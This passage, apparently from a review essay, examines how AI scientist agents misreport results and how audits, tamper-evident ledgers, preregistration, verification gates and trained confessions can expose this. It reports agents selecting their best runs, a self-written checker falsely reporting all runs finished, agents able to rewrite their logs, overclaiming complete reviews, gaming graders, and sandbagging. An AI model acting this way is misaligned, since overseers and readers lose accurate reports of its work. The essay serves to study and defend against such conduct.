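If 20% of papers have the fault, about 24% of the papers flagged by an auditor with only the paper would actually have it, little better than picking papers at random. For 80% of the flags to be right, the auditor with the logs would have to cut its false alarm rate from 27% to about 4%. Until then, a flag is enough reason for a person to check the log, but not to reject the paper. The fault may affect more than half the papers from AI scientist systems that choose their best result by design. In that case, the bigger danger is trusting the papers that the auditor clears.

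A person who reads the logs can find out whether an agent knew it was selecting results, as well as whether it did so. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen at the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents in that study did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they were aware of the selection. Without it, little of the claimed improvement remained.

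### Tracing one number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to find the source of each number in a paper. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files.

The program first extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It skips other whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. The evaluation also leaves out numbers with only one significant digit because they match too many things. For each number, the program stores the surrounding 160 characters as context or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

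It then searches the agent's result files for values that round to the reported number. It excludes the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number the agent wrote in its own prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also skips large blocks of raw data, which rarely contain the source of a summary number.

A simple search would stop here and accept any number it found. Of the 211 results the team labelled by hand, such a search accepted 208, including 50 of the 53 that lacked proper support. Most of those 50 were misattributed, an error it can't detect.

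The program therefore compares words as well. Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words attached to the matching value, such as its label and the name of its file. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words they share and |C ∪ E| the number of different words in the two sets together. If the paper's context has ten words, the file entry has five and they share three, the score is 3/√(12 × 10), or 0.27. With only one shared word it would be 0.08, below the required minimum of 0.12.

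A wrong number can score well by chance in a file full of similar results, so the program also scores ten decoys, made by raising and lowering the number by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original number only if it reaches the minimum score and beats all ten decoys. Otherwise it abstains and reports either that it found the number without a clear source or that it found no usable match.

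One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best of these was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program abstained. The human labels matched both verdicts.

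Counting shared words can let a false claim pass. Suppose the twelve-run paper reports a validation score of 81.7% as its test accuracy, and the file labels that value "val_accuracy". The word "accuracy" and the name of the recipe could be enough for the claim to reach the minimum score. The decoys would stop the mistake only if the file also contained other validation scores close to 81.7%, such as 81.5% or 81.9%.

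Such mistakes were uncommon. Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable according to the labels, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. On papers the team had set aside until the rules were final, the program was right 27 times out of 29. The word score accounted for nearly all of this accuracy. The decoys added nothing on the labelled numbers, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong values the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys would matter more if agents often invented numbers.

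### Why an uncertified number isn't a false one

In a typical paper with 100 numerical results, the program would certify about 23, nearly all correctly. Judging by the papers the team had set aside, about 44 of the other 77 would also be traceable, so treating all 77 as unsupported would be wrong for most of them.

The team examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had failed to certify. In 13 cases the score fell just short, typically because one sentence reported several results and the extra words weakened the match. In 18 cases a different entry scored higher than the true source, and in the other six the decoys matched equally well.

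Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5. For each number, the model received the labelling guide, the context and the three best matches from the files. The comparison covers 129 results that the team had not used to adjust any method.

| Method | Results accepted | Accepted results that were traceable | Traceable results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the number alone | 127 | 74% | 100% |
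| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 89% | 97% |
| The program | 57 | 89% | 54% |
| Both the program and Claude | 52 | 98% | 54% |

(The sample contains more certifiable numbers than a typical paper, where the program finds only about a third of the traceable ones.)

The language model and the program are equally reliable when they accept a number, and the model finds far more of the traceable ones. But the model also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported results in the full set of 211 labelled results, while the program accepted seven. The team recommends letting the program certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. The model was right 80% of the time when it classified one of the remaining numbers as traceable.

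Checking every number can also give a different picture of an agent than checking a few. The official judge in *Into the Unknown* gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high marks for integrity, but the program certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper involved tracing numbers, and those mostly covered headline figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that many of the less prominent numbers are hard to trace, but they read only 14 of the uncertified ones. Some of those were traceable, and the agent had calculated others while writing and hadn't saved them.

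### A second judge passes twice as many papers

Verdicts on whole papers depend on which model grades them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers using the same instructions and criteria as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and it failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

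The judges were closer in strictness than these totals suggest. On average, the official judge marked about 16% of each paper's integrity criteria as failed, and the second judge about 11%. But a paper passes only if it meets all of its roughly 18 criteria, so a small difference in strictness has a large effect on the pass rate. If each criterion had an independent 95% chance of being met, 40% of papers would pass. At 97%, 58% would.

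Some of the disagreement may be noise. The second judge graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. In a separate test in *Into the Unknown*, both judges graded the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times on 87% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 69%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the disagreements to real differences in judgement, but their evidence that the second judge is consistent comes from just four papers. A split of seven to one would occur about 7% of the time if the judges were equally strict, though the difference on individual criteria is statistically significant.

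If the second judge changed verdicts at the same rates across the whole benchmark, about 84 of the 135 papers would fail on integrity, compared with 114 under the official judge. The estimate is rough because it relies on 30 papers that the team chose partly to include some that had passed. A published failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge and the rule for combining criteria are also reported.

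Comparisons between agents seem more reliable, since both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. The second judge was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the sample was too small to show whether it favoured them. It is also unknown which judge is more accurate, because no experts have settled the cases where the two disagree.

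### What the records can't show

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every paper by an AI scientist system. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined would have to change to meet this requirement. Even a complete log covers only what happened in the logged environment. A person could start the whole system twelve times, keep the project that scored 80.9% and submit its unedited log. An auditor would find only one run, with a result that matches the paper. An agent could also hide experiments by running them on a machine that keeps no log.

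A log alone cannot show that an agent did everything it had planned, so an auditor also needs the original plan. In one project in *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check whether all the runs had finished. The program took its list of runs from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 finished, although four planned runs had never started.

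Agents can often edit the records too. Luo and colleagues rewrote project logs to match the faults they had inserted, and an agent with access to its own logs could rewrite them to hide a fault. The number-tracing program would probably accept an invented accuracy figure if the agent had saved it under a clear label. The decoys wouldn't help catch it because, unlike them, the invented figure would be in the file. Auditors can put more trust in records that the computing system writes and the agent can't change.

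Finally, an experiment can be worthless even if its records are complete and genuine. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that code can run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. When the agent in Trehan and Chopra's project gave its baseline dummy rewards of zero, the baseline really did perform badly, and a paper could have reported its scores accurately. An auditor comparing the paper with the code might notice if the paper misdescribed the rewards. But if it described them correctly, the paper could pass every check in this section, and only someone who understood the experiment would see that the comparison was meaningless.

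## Research procedures that keep failed runs in the report

Telling an agent to keep honest records isn't enough. The task instructions in *Into the Unknown* set out rules of conduct, including that every number in a paper must trace to a log entry, and most of the papers still failed the integrity check. The alternative is to build the rules into the agent's environment, so that the agent can't start a run without leaving a record or claim success before a check has passed.

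### A dated plan

Before the first run, the agent should commit to a main measure, a number of runs, a rule for stopping and a result that would count as failure. Suppose the agent from the twelve-run example wants to test its recipe properly. It registers 24 runs with new seeds, and its main measure is average accuracy on a fresh set of test images. The standard recipe averages 80.0% on these images over enough runs to treat the figure as exact. The agent will stop after 24 runs and won't repeat any that crash.

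The plan sets 0.5 points as the smallest gain worth having. The earlier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.64 points, so 24 runs should give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.3 points. The agent may claim success if the average gain is at least 0.5 points and the whole interval lies above zero. The recipe fails if the whole interval lies below 0.5 points, and any other result is inconclusive.

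Some researchers who study AI agents already work this way. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), for example, describes a plan to run each of three methods once on each of five software projects. The plan ruled out repeating a valid run to get a better result. One of the fifteen combinations failed repeatedly, so before the fifth attempt the researchers wrote down that they would record it as missing if it failed again. It did, so they had to leave their largest project out of the main comparisons.

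*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of how reliably agents work in combination, discloses two departures from its registered plan. Some conditions had fewer runs than planned, and the researchers chose the statistic for one hypothesis after seeing a result opposite to their prediction. Readers can discount the finding on that hypothesis because the plan shows the original test.

A vague plan doesn't prevent selective reporting, because an agent that registers only that the recipe will "improve performance" can later pick whichever measure improved. Even an exact plan can be coded incorrectly. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), the registered rule required an effect above a threshold in both of two model families, but the script that produced the verdict accepted a single model and measure. Both rules gave the same answer in that case. An agent could avoid such mismatches by registering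 the decision script itself, which the environment would then run unchanged.

The date also needs independent confirmation. Both papers relied on timestamps in their own code repositories and acknowledge that this is weaker than using an outside registry.

### When the agent can run the study first

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting anyone can't know which analysis will succeed. But an AI agent can run the whole study in an afternoon, keep the version that worked and then register it as if it were a prediction.

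Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses this problem for studies in which AI agents are the experimental subjects. Some economists doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because cost no longer limits the search. The proposed template asks researchers how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and has them attest that data collection hasn't begun. It also allows staged plans, in which a pilot result can change the design if the researchers wrote the rule for the change in advance. If they plan to test several variants, they must list them all and report them all. (The Agentic Bootstrap, by contrast, reconstructs the alternatives afterwards.)

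A dishonest researcher can still lie about the pilot, but when the researcher is an agent, the environment's records show any runs that came before the plan. The environment can also keep the final test images sealed and draw the random seeds only after registration. This restores some of the protection that a psychologist gets by registering a study before recruiting participants.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose another way to keep the data unavailable while the analysis is being chosen. Their protocol covers studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label texts. The researcher chooses prompts and settings using current models, then registers them with the analysis and a list of eligible model families. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released afterwards.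 Because that model wasn't available before registration, the researcher can't have tuned the prompts to it.

They tested the protocol on two questions with no true effect. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the peer reviews and 32 of 44 for the calorie question. They also preregistered their own experiment, and six of the seven hacks that worked on the last model before registration failed on the first model after it.

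The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that guessed on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of hacks would disappear on the next model by chance, close to the 73% observed. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The protocol does remove lucky results, but this task barely tests whether it removes a bias that a prompt reliably produces. The reviews test this better, though later models also made fewer mistakes on them, which would stop some hacks even without preregistration.

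Under the protocol, someone who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days (mean 14.5) for the next eligible model. In a simulation with real effects added to the diary data, switching to the next model detected them about as often as repeating the test on the same one. A researcher could still register many plans and report only the one that worked, although some registries flag near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public. Thomas and colleagues recommend the protocol for AI scientist systems but haven't tested it on one. It wouldn't help with the image recipe, because no language model does the measuring there.

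### A ledger the agent can't edit

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent records its own failed runs. It fills in a fixed template for every hypothesis, giving the motivation, the exact change, the computing budget and the result. The system reverts any change that doesn't improve the score, so this log is the main record of failed ideas. The log is useful, but the agent decides how to describe each failure.

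A run ledger is safer if the execution environment writes it. The agent then has to start every run through a launcher that records the time, code version, settings, seed and purpose before the run begins, so even a crashed run has an entry. When the run ends, the launcher adds the score or the error message. If the environment also holds the test labels, the agent can't get a test score without creating an entry.

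The environment can use a hash chain to reveal later changes to the ledger. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each ledger entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone deleted the entry for run 7, the hash stored in run 8's entry would no longer match the entry before it. Someone who controlled the whole ledger could hide the deletion by recomputing every later hash, so the environment should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party.

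Automatic record-keeping is older than language models. According to Ding and colleagues, the Robot Scientist programme, which automated yeast genetics two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and the origin of its results in machine-readable form.

### The results paragraph that 24 runs force

Suppose the agent carries out its plan and the ledger contains these results:

| Outcome | Runs | Test accuracy |
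|---|---|---|
| Crashed because training became unstable | 3 | None |
| Crashed because memory ran out | 2 | None |
| Finished at or below the baseline | 13 | 78.6% to 80.0% |
| Finished above the baseline | 6 | 80.1% to 81.1% |
| All runs started | 24 | Average of the 19 finished runs: 79.8% |

Without the ledger, the agent could write that its recipe "reaches 81.1%, a gain of 1.1 points". With it, the paper has to include something like this:

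> We started 24 runs, as planned. Five crashed, three of them because training became unstable. Of the 19 that finished, 13 scored at or below the baseline of 80.0% and six scored above it. The average was 79.8%, a difference of −0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.1). The interval excludes the gain of 0.5 points we had set as the smallest worth having, so the recipe failed its test. The best run scored 81.1%. We departed from the plan once, by moving the last ten runs to a different type of GPU. We did twelve exploratory runs before writing the plan and list them in a separate table.

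The average leaves out the five runs that crashed, but including them probably would not have raised it enough to show a useful gain. For all 24 runs to average 80.5%, those five would have had to average 83.2%, about two points above the best run that finished. Three of the five crashed because training was unstable, so the crashes are more likely evidence against the recipe.

A program should build the table from the ledger and compare it with the registered plan. If the program took its list of runs from the agent's own script, it could miss some, as the self-written checker did when it missed four runs.

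The agent could still hide failures by labeling them as debugging runs. If it did this to the nine lowest-scoring runs, the other ten would average 80.3%, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.6 points, which would turn a negative result into an inconclusive one with an encouraging average. The launcher should require the label before the run starts, so that the agent can't choose it after seeing the score, and should give debugging runs no access to the test images.

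### Making a claim of success pass a check

The environment can also block a claim that lacks evidence. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested this with two gates. Before execution, the agent writes a contract that names the run, the files it must produce and the measures to record. At the approval gate, three other agents check the contract and reject it if it has missing fields or placeholders such as "to be generated". After execution, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program for tracking experiments, to check that the run exists and finished and that the files are there. The gate checks the measures only if the contract requires it.

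Chen compared three versions of the system on eight short tasks, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Version | Tasks verified | False claims, as Chen counts them | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking for self-criticism | 0 of 8 | 8 | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 | 2 | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | 0 | 26 minutes |

With only prompts, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks but had verifiable evidence for none. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. Chen's overall and task-by-task tables differ on the middle row.

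The first row doesn't prove that the agent failed to do the work, because that version didn't require it to log anything in MLflow. The two false claims in the second row are also questionable. By Chen's account, the verification gate caught both, so it had already stopped the false reports. The approval gate helped by catching bad contracts early, which prevented wasted runs and let the agent fix the contracts. Chen ran each task once and argues that this is enough because a file either exists or doesn't. That is true of the check, but an agent may behave differently on another attempt.

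For research papers, the bigger limitation is that the gates check values the agent's own code writes to MLflow, so an invented accuracy could pass. The gates also examine one run at a time, so the best of 24 runs would pass as easily as a single planned run. If a measure falls outside the required range, the system sends the agent back to revise the contract, on the assumption that the criteria were wrong. An agent whose recipe scored 79.8% could respond by lowering the target. A gate for research should freeze the target and let the agent publish the result as a failure. In the 24-run example, it would reject the word "improves" but accept the paragraph above.

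*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* applies a similar idea to longer projects. In its XCIENTIST system, contracts specify the comparisons each stage needs, separate validators inspect the output, and failed checks and repairs stay in the record. The developers themselves audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. Across all tasks combined, they couldn't verify about 7% of the links between XCIENTIST's claims and their support, compared with 50% for the other systems. Confirmed mismatches were rare in both groups, at about 1% and 4%, so the audit mainly shows that XCIENTIST kept better records.

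### Linking each claim to its evidence

Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose recording the link between a claim and its evidence while the agent works. Each important claim would get a log entry linked to the file and the exact value that support it. If a draft reported 87.4% and the results file contained 84.7%, a checker would add a failed verdict with both numbers. The agent could correct the sentence, but the original claim and the verdict would remain in the log. The log would also keep rejected candidates, so a failed replication would stay on record after the agent moved on. If part of the record had to stay private, readers would still see that an entry existed.

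Yin and colleagues propose this but report no working version or trial. They suggest testing whether independent auditors can recover the evidence for each claim, and whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with it than with the best existing records. The number-tracing program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues already does part of what they propose with ordinary files, but it has to infer which result a number came from. A recorded link would remove that guesswork, but an agent that misread its files could record the wrong link.

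Keeping more records also gives reviewers more to read. When The AI Scientist failed, its logs showed what had run but not where the reasoning went wrong, and *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) notes that people spent hours working that out. Yin and colleagues worry that their traces could become "another artifact reviewers ignore". Reviewers could also ignore a table of 24 runs in an appendix. Journals could require the abstract to state how many runs the agent started and how many beat the baseline. A program could then check both numbers against the ledger before a reviewer sees the paper.

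## Training and credit that reward reports of failure

A ledger makes an omitted run easier to find, but an agent may still get more reward for a paper that looks successful. Developers, journals and funders can change how much they reward honest reports.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an agent has a null result and can either report it plainly or spin it as a success. A plain report earns n. A spun report earns s if nobody notices and costs the agent c if someone does, which happens with probability d. The spun report earns (1 − d)s − dc on average, so honesty pays when

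n ≥ (1 − d)s − dc

If a success is worth 1, a null report is worth 0.2 and reviewers catch 30% of spin, an agent does better by reporting honestly only when the penalty for being caught is at least about 1.7, which is more than it could gain from a success. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for other values, with s = 1.

| Chance of detection | Null report earns 0.2 | Null report earns 0.5 | Null report earns 1 |
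|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 1.7 case, raising the chance of detection to 50% has a similar effect to raising the value of a null report to 0.5. When detection is rare, extra credit for null reports is more practical than a penalty of seven times the value of a success.

Reviewers also object to honest papers. If they penalise a share f of plain reports, the condition becomes

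(1 − f)n − fc ≥ (1 − d)s − dc

If reviewers object to plain and spun reports equally often, the penalties cancel out, and honesty is worthwhile only if a null result is rewarded as much as a success.

Training can produce spin even if the agent never makes this calculation. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so if spun reports score better on average, the agent will write more of them. The model applies only if the agent could have written the plain report, which isn't true of an agent that failed to notice its result was weak.

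### Graders that reward apparent success

A grader that reads only the final report will rarely catch a false claim, so d is close to zero. It may also score a report presented as complete above one with acknowledged gaps, which makes n smaller than s. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest this as a cause of overclaiming, although they didn't test it. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

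*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives another example from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model simulates the software environment that agents work in. The model learned to add assurances of success to the tool outputs it predicted, which raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate.

A task can also penalise honesty. In a coding example from *DecepEval* (2026), the prompt included a warning that honestly reporting that the code was unmodified would bring an immediate penalty. In an aviation safety example, the agent would lose a reward if it acted on updated information. Under neutral conditions, it used the update in its final instruction.

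Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming without adding such pressure. They asked 12 current models to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

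After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out later, yet they were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Without an untrained version for comparison, this doesn't prove that the training had no effect. The review tasks were feasible but tedious, and a model could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped half the files. The rate may not apply to ordinary work, since the researchers designed demanding scenarios after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

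Developers' own measurements are harder to compare. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this figure covers misalignment in general.

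### Asking for a separate report

Agents can often supply information missing from their reports if someone asks. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned agents about the state of their work on 37 coding tasks. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions, while readers who had only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report on its own behaviour in a separate confession. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, including implicit ones, assess whether it followed each, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can keep the reward for cheating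 and earn another for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required count after each sentence, whether or not it was correct, and admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement. When OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a weak grader, its answers fooled the grader more often over time, but its confessions became more accurate.

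Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, not of the answers that broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. Almost all the failures to confess involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. A research agent that reports only its two best runs because it believes they are representative would therefore not confess to selective reporting.

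*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess even if it could fool the grader. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is the better strategy. Denying the cheating might also work half the time, but an honest confession should succeed more often because the model can easily show how it cheated.

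This argument is less convincing for partial confessions. An agent could admit to a minor fault, such as a missing random seed, and imply that nothing worse had happened. The grader would have to audit the whole project to check, and a more capable agent might be better at predicting what the grader would miss.

Barak and colleagues found that further training made the model more likely to identify its bad behaviour as a failure, instead of saying it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. A research agent might similarly admit that it left out ten runs without saying that it did so because they failed.

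Barak and colleagues also warn that models may not confess to things nobody thought to ask about. A confession request for a research agent should therefore cover how many runs it started, how it chose the one it reported, and which planned analyses are missing. An auditor could compare the answers with the ledger.

The confession does not correct the paper, so readers benefit only if they see both. If editors rejected papers because of confessions and developers trained agents on those decisions, training would again penalize confessing.

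In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave the original and trained models secret goals, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the higher cost, and told them not to reveal these goals. The original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases, but pursued the goals about as often as before. Detecting spin this way is harder, because the secret goals were written in the model's prompt, and an agent that had learned to spin results in training would have no such text to report.

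A more recent method, described in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), gives one model two roles, an assistant and an observer that reports on the assistant. Researchers rewarded the observer only when its answers about the assistant matched the assistant's behaviour. They measured how often the observer rated a bad transcript as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would score 0.5. Across five tests, including false claims to have run code, the observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.864 for general honesty training and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored below 0.7, which suggests that sharing the assistant's internal computations helps. None of the tests involved research papers.

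### Equal credit for null results

A research community can also make null reports more valuable. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. According to Maier, agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Of the studies, 22.6% reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 84% of the human papers in Fanelli's sample and 44% of registered reports in psychology.

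The low figure would be expected if equal credit encourages honest reporting, but the design doesn't isolate the effect of credit. Maier describes no comparison group that gave less credit for negative results. The experiment also grew from one laboratory to five and then 35. Its agents reviewed one another's work and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, and either practice could have discouraged spin. The agents may have tested less promising hypotheses than people do.

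A better experiment would assign equal credit to a random half of the laboratories and give all of them some tasks with no real effect to find. If the share of null results reported correctly had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between laboratories, an experiment with 35 laboratories would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points between the two halves.

Equal credit for positive and null results didn't stop agents from overclaiming. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. If a community rewards "it works" and "it doesn't work" equally but gives less credit for "we can't tell", agents still have a reason to overstate inconclusive results.

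Reviewers could also discourage openness. Agents in one laboratory founded a journal whose text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. The referees also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. These rates give d ≈ 0.69 and f ≈ 0.63 in the payoff model. With s = 1 and n = 0.2, honesty would have the higher payoff only if the penalty were at least 3.8. If the referees had caught as many broken drafts but objected to no corrected ones, a penalty of 0.16 would have been enough.

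Checking the code was more effective. During a pause in refereeing, the agent editor read the code of three submissions, found a mismatch between code and claims in each, and issued a warning. Less than two minutes later, the agent behind another paper retracted it after discovering that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant. The agent may have been responding to a higher chance of detection, or it may have learned from the warning what to look for.

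Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication pipeline. The other laboratories' papers didn't differ significantly from human preprints, so the pipeline may have mattered more than the credit rule.

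### Credit before the result

Funders can award credit before anyone knows the result, much as journals do with registered reports. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a separate community in which agents compete for computing time by submitting proposals. Credit goes to the proposal, so a laboratory loses none if its result is null. One laboratory reported that its two remedies for a demographic bias had failed, and another reported that its numerical prediction was wrong.

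Agents may still gain reputation through spin. An agent's reputation in this system depends on project success, and Asaria and colleagues leave open whether a well-executed negative result should count. If it doesn't, and reviewers can see an agent's reputation, the agent could improve its next proposal's chances by spinning its last result. Agents can also write proposals with almost no effort, and one small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with other ways of organising agents on the same computing budget, and the papers haven't had external review.

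### Selling null results

A null result can save other researchers from repeating a failed experiment, so they might pay for it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market for such results. The main obstacle is Arrow's information paradox. Buyers can't judge information without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they have no reason to pay. If a laboratory advertises that a molecule failed as a catalyst, everyone else learns to avoid it without paying.

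A registry could charge a subscription for summaries and an extra fee for full details. Alternatively, it could publish only a hash of each experiment's settings. An agent would hash the settings of its planned experiment, and a match would show that someone had already run it, without revealing the outcome. The agent could then pay for the details. Laboratories would have to describe experiments in exactly the same way, because even a difference in units would change the hash. A competitor could also guess that a registered experiment had failed if it never led to a publication.

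Payment would also create new reasons to cheat. Agents could produce meaningless experiments that others were likely to look up, or register false failures to steer rivals away from good ideas. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring sellers to deposit a stake, which they would lose if an audit exposed either practice. Suppose a fake null result costs nothing to produce and sells for a fee r, and audits catch it with probability d. To make faking unprofitable, the stake must be at least (1 − d)r/d, or nine times the fee if audits catch 10% of fakes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that stakes favour wealthy institutions.

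### When failure pays too well

If every null result earns the same credit, agents can collect credit by running many weak experiments. With 24 runs of the image recipe, an agent could measure the gain from one idea to within about 0.3 points. If it instead tested eight ideas with three runs each, the intervals would be about ±1.6 points, and most of the tests would give null results even if every idea produced a useful gain of 0.5 points.

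A journal could discourage this by giving full credit for a null result only if the interval excludes the smallest gain worth having. An inconclusive paper could earn partial credit by stating what further evidence would settle the question, as King recommends.

Rewarding confessions could also produce false ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, at rates of 17.5% to 20%. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model confessed to specific harmful goals that matched no behaviour the researchers had implanted. If 10% of papers hid a failure and an agent falsely confessed in 20% of the others, almost two-thirds of its confessions would be false, even if it admitted every real failure. Developers should therefore penalise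 false confessions as well as false denials.

Generous credit for null results may also lead agents to give up too early. Suppose more work would cost k and have a probability p of producing a genuine success. Continuing pays only if

p(s − n) > k

With s = 1 and k = 0.1, an agent that earns 0.2 for a null report should continue if its chance of success is above 12.5%. If a null report earns 0.8, the threshold rises to 50%. If it earns as much as a success, the agent should never continue. Selling records of failure could further discourage agents from continuing. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that such records can stop agents from revisiting ideas that might work under slightly different conditions.

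It is unclear whether the agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* gave up too early. Only 11% of their 125 core studies on continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without losing old skills) proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of 166 human papers. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which probably favour papers that report improvements, so publication bias could explain much of the gap.

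Better detection would encourage honesty without rewarding failure so highly. If an externally kept ledger exposed 80% of spun reports, a reward of only 0.2 for a null report would be enough to make honesty worthwhile, even with no penalty for spin. A genuine success would still receive five times that reward.

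## Why null results matter more in automated alignment research

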